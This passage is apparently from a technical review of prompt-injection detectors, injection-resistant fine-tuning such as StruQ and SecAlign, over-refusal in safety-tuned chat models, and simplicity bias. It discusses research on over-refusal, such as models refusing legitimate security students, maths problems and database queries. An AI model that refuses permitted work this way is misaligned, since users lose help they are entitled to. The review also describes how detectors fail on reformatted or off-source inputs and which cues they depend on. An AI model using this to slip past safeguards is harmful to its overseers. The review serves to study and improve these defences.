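A language model wrote NotInject's prompts, so they may not resemble what people type. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) took 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts, instructions or model behaviour from three public collections of conversations and instructions. They wrote another 600 harmless prompts to look as much like attacks as possible, such as explanations of how an attack works. Two annotators independently judged whether 200 of the prompts were harmless and agreed on 199. They rated about 98% harmless, so labelling errors cannot explain false positive rates of 30% or more.

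Three detectors were trained on the same 27,093 examples. One was a classifier that only weighs words and two-word phrases, and the other two were the small pretrained language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The rates for the language models are averages over five training runs.

| Detector | False positives, held-out harmless prompts | False positives, collected prompts about security | False positives, prompts written to resemble attacks |
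|---|---|---|---|
| Word-weighing classifier | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

The last two columns show how often a detector would block a security researcher or developer who asks almost entirely about system prompts. Few people ask about system prompts, so these columns do not estimate how often a detector would block ordinary users.

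Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of the harmless security prompts a probability of at least 0.9 of being an attack, and 63% a probability of at most 0.1, so hardly any were borderline. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for each detector and training run, but none gave both an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of at least 0.95 on ordinary test data and a false positive rate of at most 10% on the collected prompts. With DeBERTa's F1 score kept at 0.95 or above, its lowest false positive rate was 22.6% on average.

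Shire and Kim also tried a hand-written list of attack phrases and patterns. It caught 3.5% of the real attacks in the test set and flagged 22.9% of the harmless security prompts, so the listed language was more common in text about attacks than in the attacks themselves. They suggest that the trained detectors rely on the same kind of vocabulary, but this is a hypothesis that they did not test by editing prompts. The word-weighing classifier gives it some support, since its F1 score on the ordinary test data was 0.966, compared with 0.988 for DeBERTa, which shows that words and short phrases are enough to get most of that test right.

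Two general-purpose detectors did better on the security prompts. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15% and a small version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 18%. Shire and Kim read this as a sign that training specifically on injections makes the problem worse. But the two detectors also caught only 37% and 42% of the attacks, so they may have fewer false positives simply because they flag fewer prompts of any kind.

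### Position and format

Some defences train the chat model itself to resist injected instructions instead of using a separate detector. StruQ divides the prompt into an instruction part and a data part with reserved markers, and fine-tunes the model to follow only instructions in the instruction part. SecAlign builds on this by training the model on pairs of desirable and undesirable answers. In the training data for such defences, the attack often comes after the legitimate task. Li and colleagues suspected that the models learn to ignore any instructions that come later in the prompt.

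One study put two unrelated harmless questions into each prompt and recorded how often models failed to answer each one. The questions came from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. A third set of 30 competition problems is too small to add much, and no model solved any of them. The table shows the share of questions counted as refused.

| Model and defence | GPQA, first question | GPQA, second question | MMLU, first question | MMLU, second question |
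|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.0% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 14.0% | 66.0% | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 4.0% | 50.0% | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 24.0% | 16.0% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 14.0% | 34.0% | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 6.0% | 74.0% | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Llama 3 refused the second MMLU question 4% of the time without a defence and 90% of the time with StruQ. Part of this rise may come from a change in the task format. Li and colleagues say in one passage that the models without a defence were given both kinds of prompt, and in another that these models' figures come from questions asked one at a time. If the second account is right, the 4% and 90% come from different prompts as well as different models. Comparing the two questions within a prompt avoids this problem, and the gap is still very large. With StruQ,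 Llama 3 refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90%.

A more serious doubt is that the Llama 3 template puts the first question in the user's message and the second in a separate block labelled "input". StruQ is meant to make models treat such a block as data and not follow instructions in it. A model that leaves the second question unanswered may therefore be doing roughly what its developers wanted, although the system message did ask for answers to both. In that case, its reliance on position would be sensible, or at least debatable, rather than spurious.

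This objection does not apply to the Mistral template, which has both questions in the same instruction block, and the defended Mistral models still refused 62% and 90% of the second MMLU questions. Li and colleagues also tested Mistral, with and without StruQ, on prompts containing five MMLU questions each. The original model kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on, so the number of questions in the prompt cannot by itself explain the effect for Mistral.

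The Mistral results show that the defences make models neglect later tasks, but it remains unclear whether the models do so because they treat later text as an attack. The researchers counted a question as refused whenever they could not extract an answer, so a model that answers the first question and then stops gets the same score as one that objects to the second. Fine-tuning on examples with one task and one answer could teach a model to stop early even if the data contained no attacks, and the Llama 3 version with StruQ did write shorter outputs than the original. A control model fine-tuned only on the harmless examples would have distinguished the two explanations.

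Position may also affect content guards. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) fed prompts to four guards a little at a time and tracked the predicted probability that each prompt was unsafe. In one prompt, the phrase about a fictional person's credit card details dominated the result, and moving it could reverse the verdict. This example uses variants of a single prompt, which the researchers chose to motivate their own guard. Only the verdicts on complete prompts count as evidence, because a high score partway through is not an error if the harmless context comes later.

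Formatting has a large effect on injection detectors. Shire and Kim took 333 of their harmless prompts and altered each in three ways, by wrapping it in JSON (a data format that software tools often return), padding it with surrounding text, or putting a line resembling a system prompt in front of it. Their three trained detectors flagged 78% to 81% of the altered prompts, compared with 38% to 47% of the full set of unaltered prompts. No annotator checked whether the altered prompts were still harmless. This matters most for the imitation system prompt, because attacks often imitate the developer's instructions.

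### Topic

Li and colleagues also argue that the defended models do worse on topics missing from their training data. They report that average accuracy on three academic benchmarks fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama 3 with StruQ, and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. They describe this as a single-question test, separate from the two-question position test, but five of the six averages they report match those from the position test to within rounding. The drop therefore seems to be the position result counted a second time. They also had no comparison group of familiar topics, which they would need to support a claim about topic.

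PIDS-Bench gives better evidence, from tests by Shire and Kim on 250 harmless texts from each of four specialist fields, all from collections not used in training. DistilBERT flagged 0.2% of the medical texts, 1.0% of the financial ones, 2.9% of the computer code and 25.4% of the legal ones. The legal figure varied widely between training runs, but the word-weighing classifier, which gives the same result every time, flagged 25.2% of the legal texts.

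Of the four fields, only law suffered, so the detectors do not seem to be biased against unfamiliar topics in general. The legal texts came from European Court of Human Rights cases, so the cause could be legal vocabulary, formal style or length, which the test cannot separate. A change of topic can also make detectors miss attacks. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of the attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language, but only 43.5% of those phrased in the language of programming.

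### The source dataset

A detector can also use any feature that reveals which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, ran a leave-one-dataset-out test of linear probes trained on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. He used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. After he merged two very similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious, five were entirely harmless and six were mixed.

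The AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the pooled prompts in turn. It fell to 0.912 when he held out whole datasets instead. With three other language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Six of the datasets have official test sets, so he could also compare a probe trained on other prompts from the same source with one that was not. The two accuracy columns use somewhat different samples of each dataset.

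| Dataset | Contents | Malicious | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and instruction hijacking | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role play | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Company emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulation of context | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
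| Deepset | Overrides and political bias | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron result shows how a dataset can act as a cue. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. Two of the other datasets, BIPIA and LLMail, consist largely or wholly of attacks, many of them inside emails. Without Enron, most of the emails left in training were probably attacks, so a probe could lower its error by treating the email format as a sign of an attack. Fomin did not test this explanation directly.

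Mosscap is an even clearer case in which the training data cannot correct a probe's reliance on a spurious cue. Every Mosscap prompt starts with the same system message, which gives the model a secret password and tells the model never to reveal it. None of the harmless datasets uses that message, so a probe could flag every prompt that contains it without making a mistake in training.

Single-class datasets explain only part of the drop in accuracy. For five of the mixed datasets, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the source was left out of training. Fomin excluded BIPIA from that figure because 95% of its examples are malicious.

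The drop in AUC is hard to interpret because Fomin scored each left-out dataset with a separate probe and then pooled the scores. The pooled AUC therefore compares malicious prompts scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another. If one probe's scores all run low, the pooled AUC falls even when that probe ranks its own dataset well. The probes' scores do seem to differ in level, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. Even so, the ranking failed badly on some new sources and hardly at all on others. Within single datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, all scored by one probe, the AUC ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for SafeGuard.

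Wang and colleagues' probes in *False Sense of Security* also failed on new sources, catching at most 43% of the prompts in either unseen malicious dataset. Fomin's probes did better, catching between 43% and 99% of the prompts in each malicious dataset he left out of training. He trained on many more sources, which may have helped, but the two studies also used different test data.

To see how much information about the source the activations contain, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets. This doesn't show that the malicious-prompt probe uses that information. Some of it is also legitimate, because the datasets contain different kinds of attack, which a good detector should notice. Fomin found that 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector lay along the 16 directions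 in the activations that best identified the dataset, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions, so the information the probe uses partly overlaps with the information that identifies the dataset.

Fomin then looked for individual features that depend on a particular dataset. He used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a very long list of features, few of them active at once, each of which ideally stands for one concept. He fitted a probe to these features, refitted it with each dataset left out, and calculated how much of each feature's weight survived:

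r_j = minimum over datasets i of ( w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without the Enron dataset, 1.8 without Mosscap and 0.06 without Jayavibhav. It keeps 95%, 90% and 3% of its weight, so its retention is the lowest of these, 3%. Fomin reports a real feature with 3% retention. It was active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones in the pooled data, so it looked like a good sign of an attack, but almost all its weight depended on the Jayavibhav dataset.

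He called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, which gave the 14 shortcuts mentioned earlier out of the 50 features with the largest weights. Six of the 14 were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so simply counting how often each feature was active would not have identified them as shortcuts. The total depends heavily on the cut-off, and would be 7 at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

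A feature with low retention is not necessarily spurious. Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcuts, more than any other dataset Fomin lists, and it supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks. A feature that correctly detected these attacks would therefore lose most of its weight without Mosscap, just as a feature that detected the dataset's fixed system message would. Low retention shows that a feature depends on one dataset, but someone still has to check what the feature responds to.

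Part of the drop on new datasets might come from unfamiliar kinds of attack. Fomin tested this by leaving out all the datasets of one kind together. For direct requests for harmful content, this lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on other examples of the same kind had helped a lot. Accuracy barely changed for instructions hidden in emails, tables or tool outputs (62.3% to 61.6%) and for jailbreaks (70.8% to 69.8%). On LLMail, the probe scored 9.9 points higher when the other two datasets of hidden instructions were also left out. Those two datasets should have helped if the probe had learned what hidden instructions have in common. It seems to have learned mostly what was particular to each dataset, although injected emails and injected tool outputs may share little that a linear probe could detect.

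## Which cues do chat models learn to refuse?

The first few words of a chat model's response work like a classifier's label. Opening with "I'm sorry" usually commits the model to refusing, and opening with "Sure" commits it to answering, so refusal fine-tuning in effect trains a classifier to choose between these two kinds of opening. The training data attach the refusal to the whole request, including its harmless parts, as in the example of the fake testimonial video.

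Harmless training examples with the same elements would counteract this, but developers often take their harmless examples from general collections such as Alpaca, a set of varied instructions with machine-written answers. Few examples in such collections are likely to resemble the harmful requests closely.

### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues call the harmless elements that become tied to refusal *refusal triggers*. To extract them, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request to keep those events but remove the harm. They then gave the rewritten request to GPT-4o and repeated the extraction if it refused to answer. For example, a request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became a request for the steps to access the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely". The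 rewritten request is a conflict case because its intent is harmless but most of its wording comes from a request that the model learned to refuse. GPT-4o also added words, so the two requests differ by more than the removed harm.

GPT-4o next rephrased each trigger at three levels. Level 1 changed the wording but kept every entity, event and action. Level 2 could drop one of these, and level 3 could drop any number. In the example, the level 3 version was only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

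The researchers tested two models. Llama3-Uncensored is a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses anything before the training. They trained the other model, the chat version of Llama 2, with a variant of the method that puts a short agreeable phrase before each refusal. The table shows how often each model refused. In the "mixed" columns, harmful examples had a weight of 0.2 and harmless ones 0.8.

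| Request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, harmful data only | Llama 3, mixed | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, harmful data only | Llama 2, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 94.7% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 94.4% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 92.0% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 61.9% | 31.7% |

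Training Llama 3 on harmful data alone gives little evidence about triggers, because a model that had learned to refuse everything would get the same score. The results from mixed data are more informative. Llama 3 went from refusing 3.6% of the triggers to 71.4%, so the training caused nearly all of these refusals. The rate fell to 45.4% as the requests became less like the ones in training.

The results don't include how often the same trained models refuse harmless requests unrelated to the triggers. Another of the team's tests suggests that this rate could be high. After fine-tuning with Alpaca as the harmless data, Llama3-Uncensored refused 57% of the general user requests, 96% of the school maths problems and 99% of the database queries it was tested on. Before fine-tuning, it had refused hardly any of the maths problems or database queries. Xue and colleagues point out that database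 commands such as "drop" and "inject" sound dangerous, but this can't explain the refusals of maths problems. The model may have learned to refuse by default and to answer only requests that resembled Alpaca instructions. If so, the level 3 requests might get fewer refusals partly because they are short and general, like many Alpaca instructions, and not only because they are further from the harmful ones.

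The team counted refusals by searching the responses for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method misses refusals worded differently and can count an answer that includes an apology as a refusal. Such errors are very unlikely to explain a rise from 4% to 71%, but they make small differences unreliable, such as the gap of about two requests between the triggers and level 1 in Llama 3.

Xue and colleagues also looked for the triggers in the hidden states (activations) of Llama 2 after it had been trained on harmful data only. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, from the 15th layer on. For each harmless request in a separate benchmark, they found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 triggers with the most similar states, by average cosine similarity. The requests that the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than those it answered.

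They take this as strong evidence that the triggers anchor refusal, but the reasoning may be circular. The model uses the last token's state in the later layers to choose its first word, so that state probably already reflects whether a refusal is coming. Any two prompts that the model is about to refuse could look similar there, whatever led it to refuse them. Comparing the same requests in the model before this training would have avoided the problem.

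### How one refusal spreads to other prompts

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain over-refusal through the training updates themselves. Suppose that the model takes one small training step on a prompt x with the desired reply y. For another prompt x′, the log-probabilities of the possible first tokens then change by approximately

−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

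Here η is the step size, and G is the error signal, which depends on how far the model's prediction for x was from y. A converts changes in the model's raw output scores for x′ into changes in log-probability. K is the similarity term, called the empirical neural tangent kernel. Each entry of K is the dot product of two gradients, which measure how much each model parameter affects an output score for x′ and an output score for x. An entry is large and positive if the same parameters push both scores in the same direction. A step that makes refusal more likely for x then also makes it more likely for x′.

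In a toy model, a prompt's refusal score is a weighted sum of three features, each 0 or 1. All weights start at zero, so the probability of refusal starts at 0.5. A training step of size 1 on a prompt paired with a refusal adds 0.5 to the weight of every feature the prompt has. The similarity of two prompts is the number of features they share.

| Prompt | Asks for something | Contains "kill" | Targets a person | Features shared with the training prompt | Rise in refusal score |
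|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill my neighbour?" (training prompt) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| "How do hurricanes form?" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Training on one refusal has raised the scores of all three prompts. If the next step trains the model to answer the hurricane question, all three scores fall by about 0.62, because "asks for something" is the only feature whose weight changes. The hurricane question ends up slightly below its starting point of zero, but the Python question is still at about 0.38. Ordinary harmless examples can undo the increase for ordinary prompts, but removing the weight on "kill" requires harmless examples that contain the word.

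Lu and colleagues observed a similar pattern in real models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The three models refused between 28% and 66% of the harmless but toxic-looking prompts in OR-Bench. In the early and middle stages of training, the smallest model's probability of refusing an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10%.

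They then estimated K for 25 toxic prompts, 25 prompts that only looked toxic and 25 ordinary ones. For each pair of prompts, they divided the overall size of the matrix K(x′, x) by that of K(x′, x′) to get a single similarity score. The similarity between toxic and toxic-looking prompts was high and stayed fairly stable throughout training. They conclude that the pretrained model already treats the two kinds of prompt as alike, and that the effects of safety training on one therefore spread to the other.

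The measurement only partly supports this. The size of a matrix is never negative, so it shows how strongly two prompts are linked but not whether a training step on one raises or lowers refusal of the other. The toxic and toxic-looking prompts both came from XSTest, while the ordinary ones came from Alpaca, so some of the similarity may reflect a shared style. The toxic-looking prompts were also more similar to the Alpaca prompts than the Alpaca prompts were to each other, which the researchers cannot fully explain. Their remedy provides better evidence, because training the models to separate toxic from toxic-looking prompts before the safety training reduced both the similarity and the over-refusal.

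K also doesn't show what makes two prompts similar. It would be high whether they share a word, a sentence form or a topic, as long as the model processes them with the same parameters.

### The fixed refusal statement

Each training step depends on the reply as well as the prompt, so the wording of the refusals should matter too. To test this, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 harmful requests, keeping the prompts the same and changing only the replies to the harmful requests. They divided each refusal into a standard statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale, which explains why the request is harmful.

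The table shows the share of harmless prompts in XSTest that the models then failed to answer. A language model classified the responses by strict criteria that also counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. Its labels closely matched those of human annotators.

| Reply to harmful requests in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 61% | 51% | 56% | 63% |
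| Statement only | 52% | 44% | 50% | 69% |
| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 42% | 43% | 44% | 39% |
| Statement after the rationale | 40% | 40% | 46% | 39% |
| Rationale only | 29% | 25% | 32% | 35% |

Leaving out the statement cut over-refusal by 24 to 32 percentage points compared with the usual format. With every version, the models complied with at most 6% of the harmful requests in two benchmarks. Rationales alone raised compliance on one of these benchmarks from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral, but with GPT-5.1 as a second judge, the increase was smaller for Llama and absent for Mistral.

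The prompts were the same in every version of the training data, so a word such as "kill" was equally good evidence of harm in each. The correlation between cue and label therefore can't explain the differences in the table. How strongly a model relies on a cue also depends on what it has to produce in response.

Response length doesn't explain the differences either. Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, making it about as long as a refusal statement, but over-refusal stayed well below the level for statements alone. The statement's fixed form also seems to matter more than its meaning. When they replaced the statement with "Thank you for asking!", which expresses no refusal, Llama still failed to answer 56% of the harmless XSTest prompts. With 15 differently worded refusal statements in place of the standard one, the rate was 45%.

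A fixed opening likely turns the reply into a yes-or-no decision on the first token. Every harmful example then raises the probability of the same few words, and raises it somewhat for any prompt that shares features with the harmful ones. A rationale usually starts with something specific to the request, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal". Training on that example makes "Counterfeiting" a more likely first word, but an answer about balloons is unlikely to start that way. Consistent with this explanation, Kim and Kim found that models trained with a fixed opening concentrated their first-token predictions on fewer words, both for harmful prompts and for harmless ones that looked harmful.

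Training updates cannot be the whole explanation, though. Kim and Kim also put five example exchanges, two of them about safety, into the prompts of pretrained models. Llama failed to answer 48% of the harmless XSTest prompts when the safety examples had a statement and a rationale, and 19% when they had only a rationale. Gradient similarity can't have caused this difference, because no parameters changed. A model may copy a fixed phrase more readily than an explanation that it has to adapt to the request.

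To see which words the models relied on, the researchers blanked out one word of a prompt at a time and measured how the model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply changed. They sorted the results by hand for 79 harmless XSTest prompts. In the Llama model trained with statements and rationales, the influential words were "risky" ones in 61% of the prompts and words central to the meaning in 9%. In the model trained with rationales only, they were central to the meaning in 99%. This comparison depends on the researchers' judgement of which words are central, and the test measured changes in uncertainty rather than in the probability of refusal.

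Their most direct test of a word as a cue used "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They made five versions of the training data from the same 256 harmful requests, one for each word. In each version, replies to the roughly 51 requests containing that word began with a refusal statement, and the other replies gave only a rationale. They then tested every model on 50 harmless requests for each word.

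| Word in the harmless request | No statements in training | Statement tied to this word | Statement tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 20% refused | 30% | 14–20% |
| kill | 18% | 24% | 14–20% |
| money | 40% | 64% | 58% |
| steal | 36% | 48% | 30–36% |
| shoot | 12% | 28% | 10–12% |

The individual differences are small, at just three requests for "kill". Refusals of "money" requests rose in every version, so most of that increase had nothing to do with the word. But for each of the five words, the model with the statement tied to that word refused the most. If the statement's placement made no difference and the words were independent, this would happen about once in 3,000 times. The experiment shows that a refusal statement can make a model more likely to refuse the kind of requests it appeared with. It doesn't quite prove that the word itself is the cue, because harmful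 requests that contain "drug" also share a topic.

### Opening words in vision-language models

Opening words are a cleaner test case for spurious cues because they reveal little about a query's topic. Chen and colleagues studied models that answer questions about images. In VLGuard, a dataset for training these models to refuse harmful queries, "what" opened more than 80% of the safe queries, while "share" opened only unsafe ones. Similarly, question words were a sign of safety in WildGuard's training data.

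A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model fine-tuned on VLGuard refused 4.5% of harmless queries in their original wording and 91.8% when they were rewritten to begin with "Share". Without safety fine-tuning, the same model refused 0.4% of both versions, so the increase did not come from an existing tendency to refuse the new wording. A 13-billion-parameter version behaved almost identically. The fine-tuned model also answered harmful queries much more often when they began with a word typical of safe ones.

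Turning a question into a request that starts with "Share" also changes the sentence's grammar, so the model might be responding to the grammatical form rather than the word. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing only "Share" with a blank token, and the probability of refusal fell. The word therefore has some effect of its own, although removing the verb also makes the sentence less clearly a request.

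The effect is far larger than any in the keyword experiment, probably because the cue was so reliable. In the VLGuard training data, it was always correct to refuse a query beginning with "Share", whereas "kill" can also appear in the harmless examples.

### Surface wording or closeness in meaning?

A competing explanation for over-refusal is that models react to the meaning of a request rather than to its words. They may refuse harmless requests because these are close in meaning to harmful ones. For example, asking how a virus spreads between computers is close to asking for help spreading one.

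Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that the chat models they studied respond to closeness in meaning and not to keywords. They analysed 2,390 conversations from a student cyber defence competition, in which three models released in 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, although all the requests were legitimate. The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. However, a classifier trained to predict refusals only from whether a prompt contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation had an AUC of 0.572, while one that used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) had an AUC of 0.827.

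The comparison puts the keywords at a disadvantage. The refusal rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained any of the listed words. A yes-or-no feature gives the other 95% the same score, so its AUC would be only about 0.54, even though requests containing the words were refused nearly three times as often as the rest. Embeddings also represent vocabulary as well as meaning, so a classifier that used all the words in each prompt would have been a fairer comparison. Still, the listed words can't explain most of the refusals, since about 87% of the refused requests contained none of them.

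One result in the same data fits neither reading well. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which users said they were authorised or on the defending team, and 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers removed these claims but kept the task, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. If the claims are true, they make a request more clearly harmless, so a model that understood the intent should refuse less often. But attackers often make the same claims falsely, and a model cannot check them. Treating the claims as a warning sign may therefore be reasonable, even though it led the models to wrongly refuse these students' requests.

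The rephrasing experiment by Xue and colleagues gives the rival reading better support. Paraphrasing the triggers without changing their content left Llama 3's refusal rate almost unchanged, while dropping content lowered it considerably. But the paraphrases could keep the most telling nouns and verbs, as in the team's example, which kept "filing cabinet", "retrieve" and "documents". The result is therefore evidence against sentence form as the main cue in this model, but it doesn't rule out content words.

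Some refusals of harmless requests suggest that models respond to a single word rather than to closeness in meaning to harmful requests. After training with refusal statements, Kim and Kim's Llama model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, a request that has little in common with blowing up a house except the verb. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), a study of small open-weight models, also describes harmless requests that a model declines because of a single word. It found that adding certain unrelated words to harmful requests reduced refusals, which closeness in meaning would not predict. The study calls these effects modest.

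The two readings are compatible, and how far each applies seems to depend on the training data. In VLGuard, an opening word separated part of the data perfectly, and the models used it. The harmful requests that Xue and colleagues used apparently had no such word, and their models seem to have relied on the remaining content. Closeness in meaning is also a spurious cue. A lawful request to retrieve documents from an office is close in meaning to a plan to steal them, and a model that refuses it for that reason is relying on a property that does not make it harmful.

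## What is simplicity bias, and what does it predict in small networks?

For the VLGuard queries that began with "Share", harmful intent predicted the refusal just as well as the opening word did, but the fine-tuned models relied largely on the word. A preference for simple features, or simplicity bias, would explain this. Most of the evidence for it comes from small networks trained from random weights on artificial data, where researchers control how reliable and how simple each feature is.

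### Four meanings of "simple"

The first meaning concerns the decision boundary, which is where the classifier's predicted label changes in the space of possible inputs. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, count the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. One piece is enough if harmful examples have high values of a feature and harmless ones have low values, but the boundary needs four if the labels alternate across five bands of values.

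A feature can also be simple because it takes few words to describe. Kolmogorov complexity formalizes this as the length of the shortest program that computes the label. Nobody can calculate it exactly, so researchers estimate it.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity bias as a network's output depending on only a few input directions, even though the rest of the input would also predict the label well. A direction is a weighted sum of the input numbers.

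The fourth meaning is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this *availability* in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. A feature is more available if, for example, it fills more of an image or has larger numerical values.

These measures can disagree. Suppose a classifier receives the counts of 1,000 different words in a prompt and the number of question marks, which is never more than nine. Two features each predict the label perfectly. One is a weighted sum of the word counts, with an arbitrary weight for each word, and a prompt is harmful if the sum is above zero. The other is whether the number of question marks is odd.

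| Measure | Weighted word counts | Odd number of question marks | Simpler feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces in the boundary | 1 | 9 | Word counts |
| Description | 1,000 arbitrary weights | One short sentence | Question marks |
| Input directions | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Ease of read-out | A linear classifier can use it | A linear classifier cannot use it | Word counts |

### Randomising one feature at a time

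In Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, each example is a list of 50 numbers, any one of which is enough to predict the label. In one dataset, a single cut on the first number separates the classes, while each of the other 49 takes four cuts. In another, the first number takes four cuts and each of the others takes six. The team also built an image dataset by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a photo, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. The digit is the simpler feature.

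To test whether a trained network used a feature, they replaced the feature's value in each test example with the value from another random example. This keeps the values realistic but breaks their link to the label. If performance falls to chance, the network depends on that feature, and if performance doesn't change, the network ignores it. Their AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, unlike the AUC used so far in this text, but 0.5 is still chance and 1 is still perfect.

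Randomising the simplest feature lowered the AUC to 0.5. Randomising all the complex features at once left it at 1.0 and barely changed the networks' output scores. This happened with three kinds of network, and also when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one.

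Four larger image networks relied on the digit in the same way. This result is slightly less clear because one of those networks reached only 95.4% accuracy on the photos alone, so the digit was also the more reliable feature in practice.

In another experiment, the simple feature was right for 95% of examples, as often as "step by step" in the invented training set, while each complex feature was always right. Six small networks still relied only on the simple feature and got 94% to 95% of new examples right. Their accuracy on the training data was 98% or higher, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a feature that explained them. Searching over learning rates and other training settings did not help. Noisy labels can't explain this result, because the networks relied on the less reliable feature.

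### Theory for networks with one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero. The proof uses data made of noise and two features, one that needs a single cut to separate the classes and one that needs two.

The first training steps show why the network comes to rely on the simpler feature. Suppose that feature is 1 for harmful examples and −1 for harmless ones, while the other is 0 for harmless examples and either 1 or −1, equally often, for harmful ones. Increasing the weight on the simpler feature improves the prediction for every example. Increasing the weight on the other helps with half the harmful examples and hurts with the other half, so training barely changes it. Once the simpler feature predicts the labels well, little error is left to drive further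 learning. In the theorem, the weight on the simpler feature ends up larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

Morwani and colleagues extended the result to a wider class of data. They proved that if only one feature can separate the labels with a single cut, an infinitely wide network whose training converges will use only that feature. The proof also assumes that the features are independent of each other among examples with the same label. Safety data are unlikely to meet this condition, since harmful prompts that contain "kill" also tend to share a topic.

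Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, dropped the requirement that a single linear boundary can separate the labels. If the initial weights are small, the hidden units that matter align early in training with a few directions determined by the data, regardless of the number of units. The result for the end of training covers only one specific data pattern and depends on an assumption they checked by experiment.

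They also tested an image network on a ten-class version of the digit-and-photo data. After training it, they broke the link between digit and photo and fitted a simple classifier to predict the photo's class from the network's last layer. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained only on photos. Guessing would give 10%, so the network had kept some information about the photo. A network whose output depends only on a cue may therefore still represent other features.

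In their test that most resembles a safety probe, Morwani and colleagues trained a small network with 100 hidden units to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using the 2,048-dimensional activations of a fixed, pretrained image model. They then combined the activations of two photos, taking three directions from one and everything else from the other. The network's prediction matched the first photo's label 91.5% of the time, almost the same as its 91.9% accuracy on unmixed photos, and the second photo's label only 62.5% of the time. A separate network trained without those three directions also did well. These results show that the first network used very little of the available information, but not whether the three directions represented the bird or the background.

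### Which of several equally reliable cues wins?

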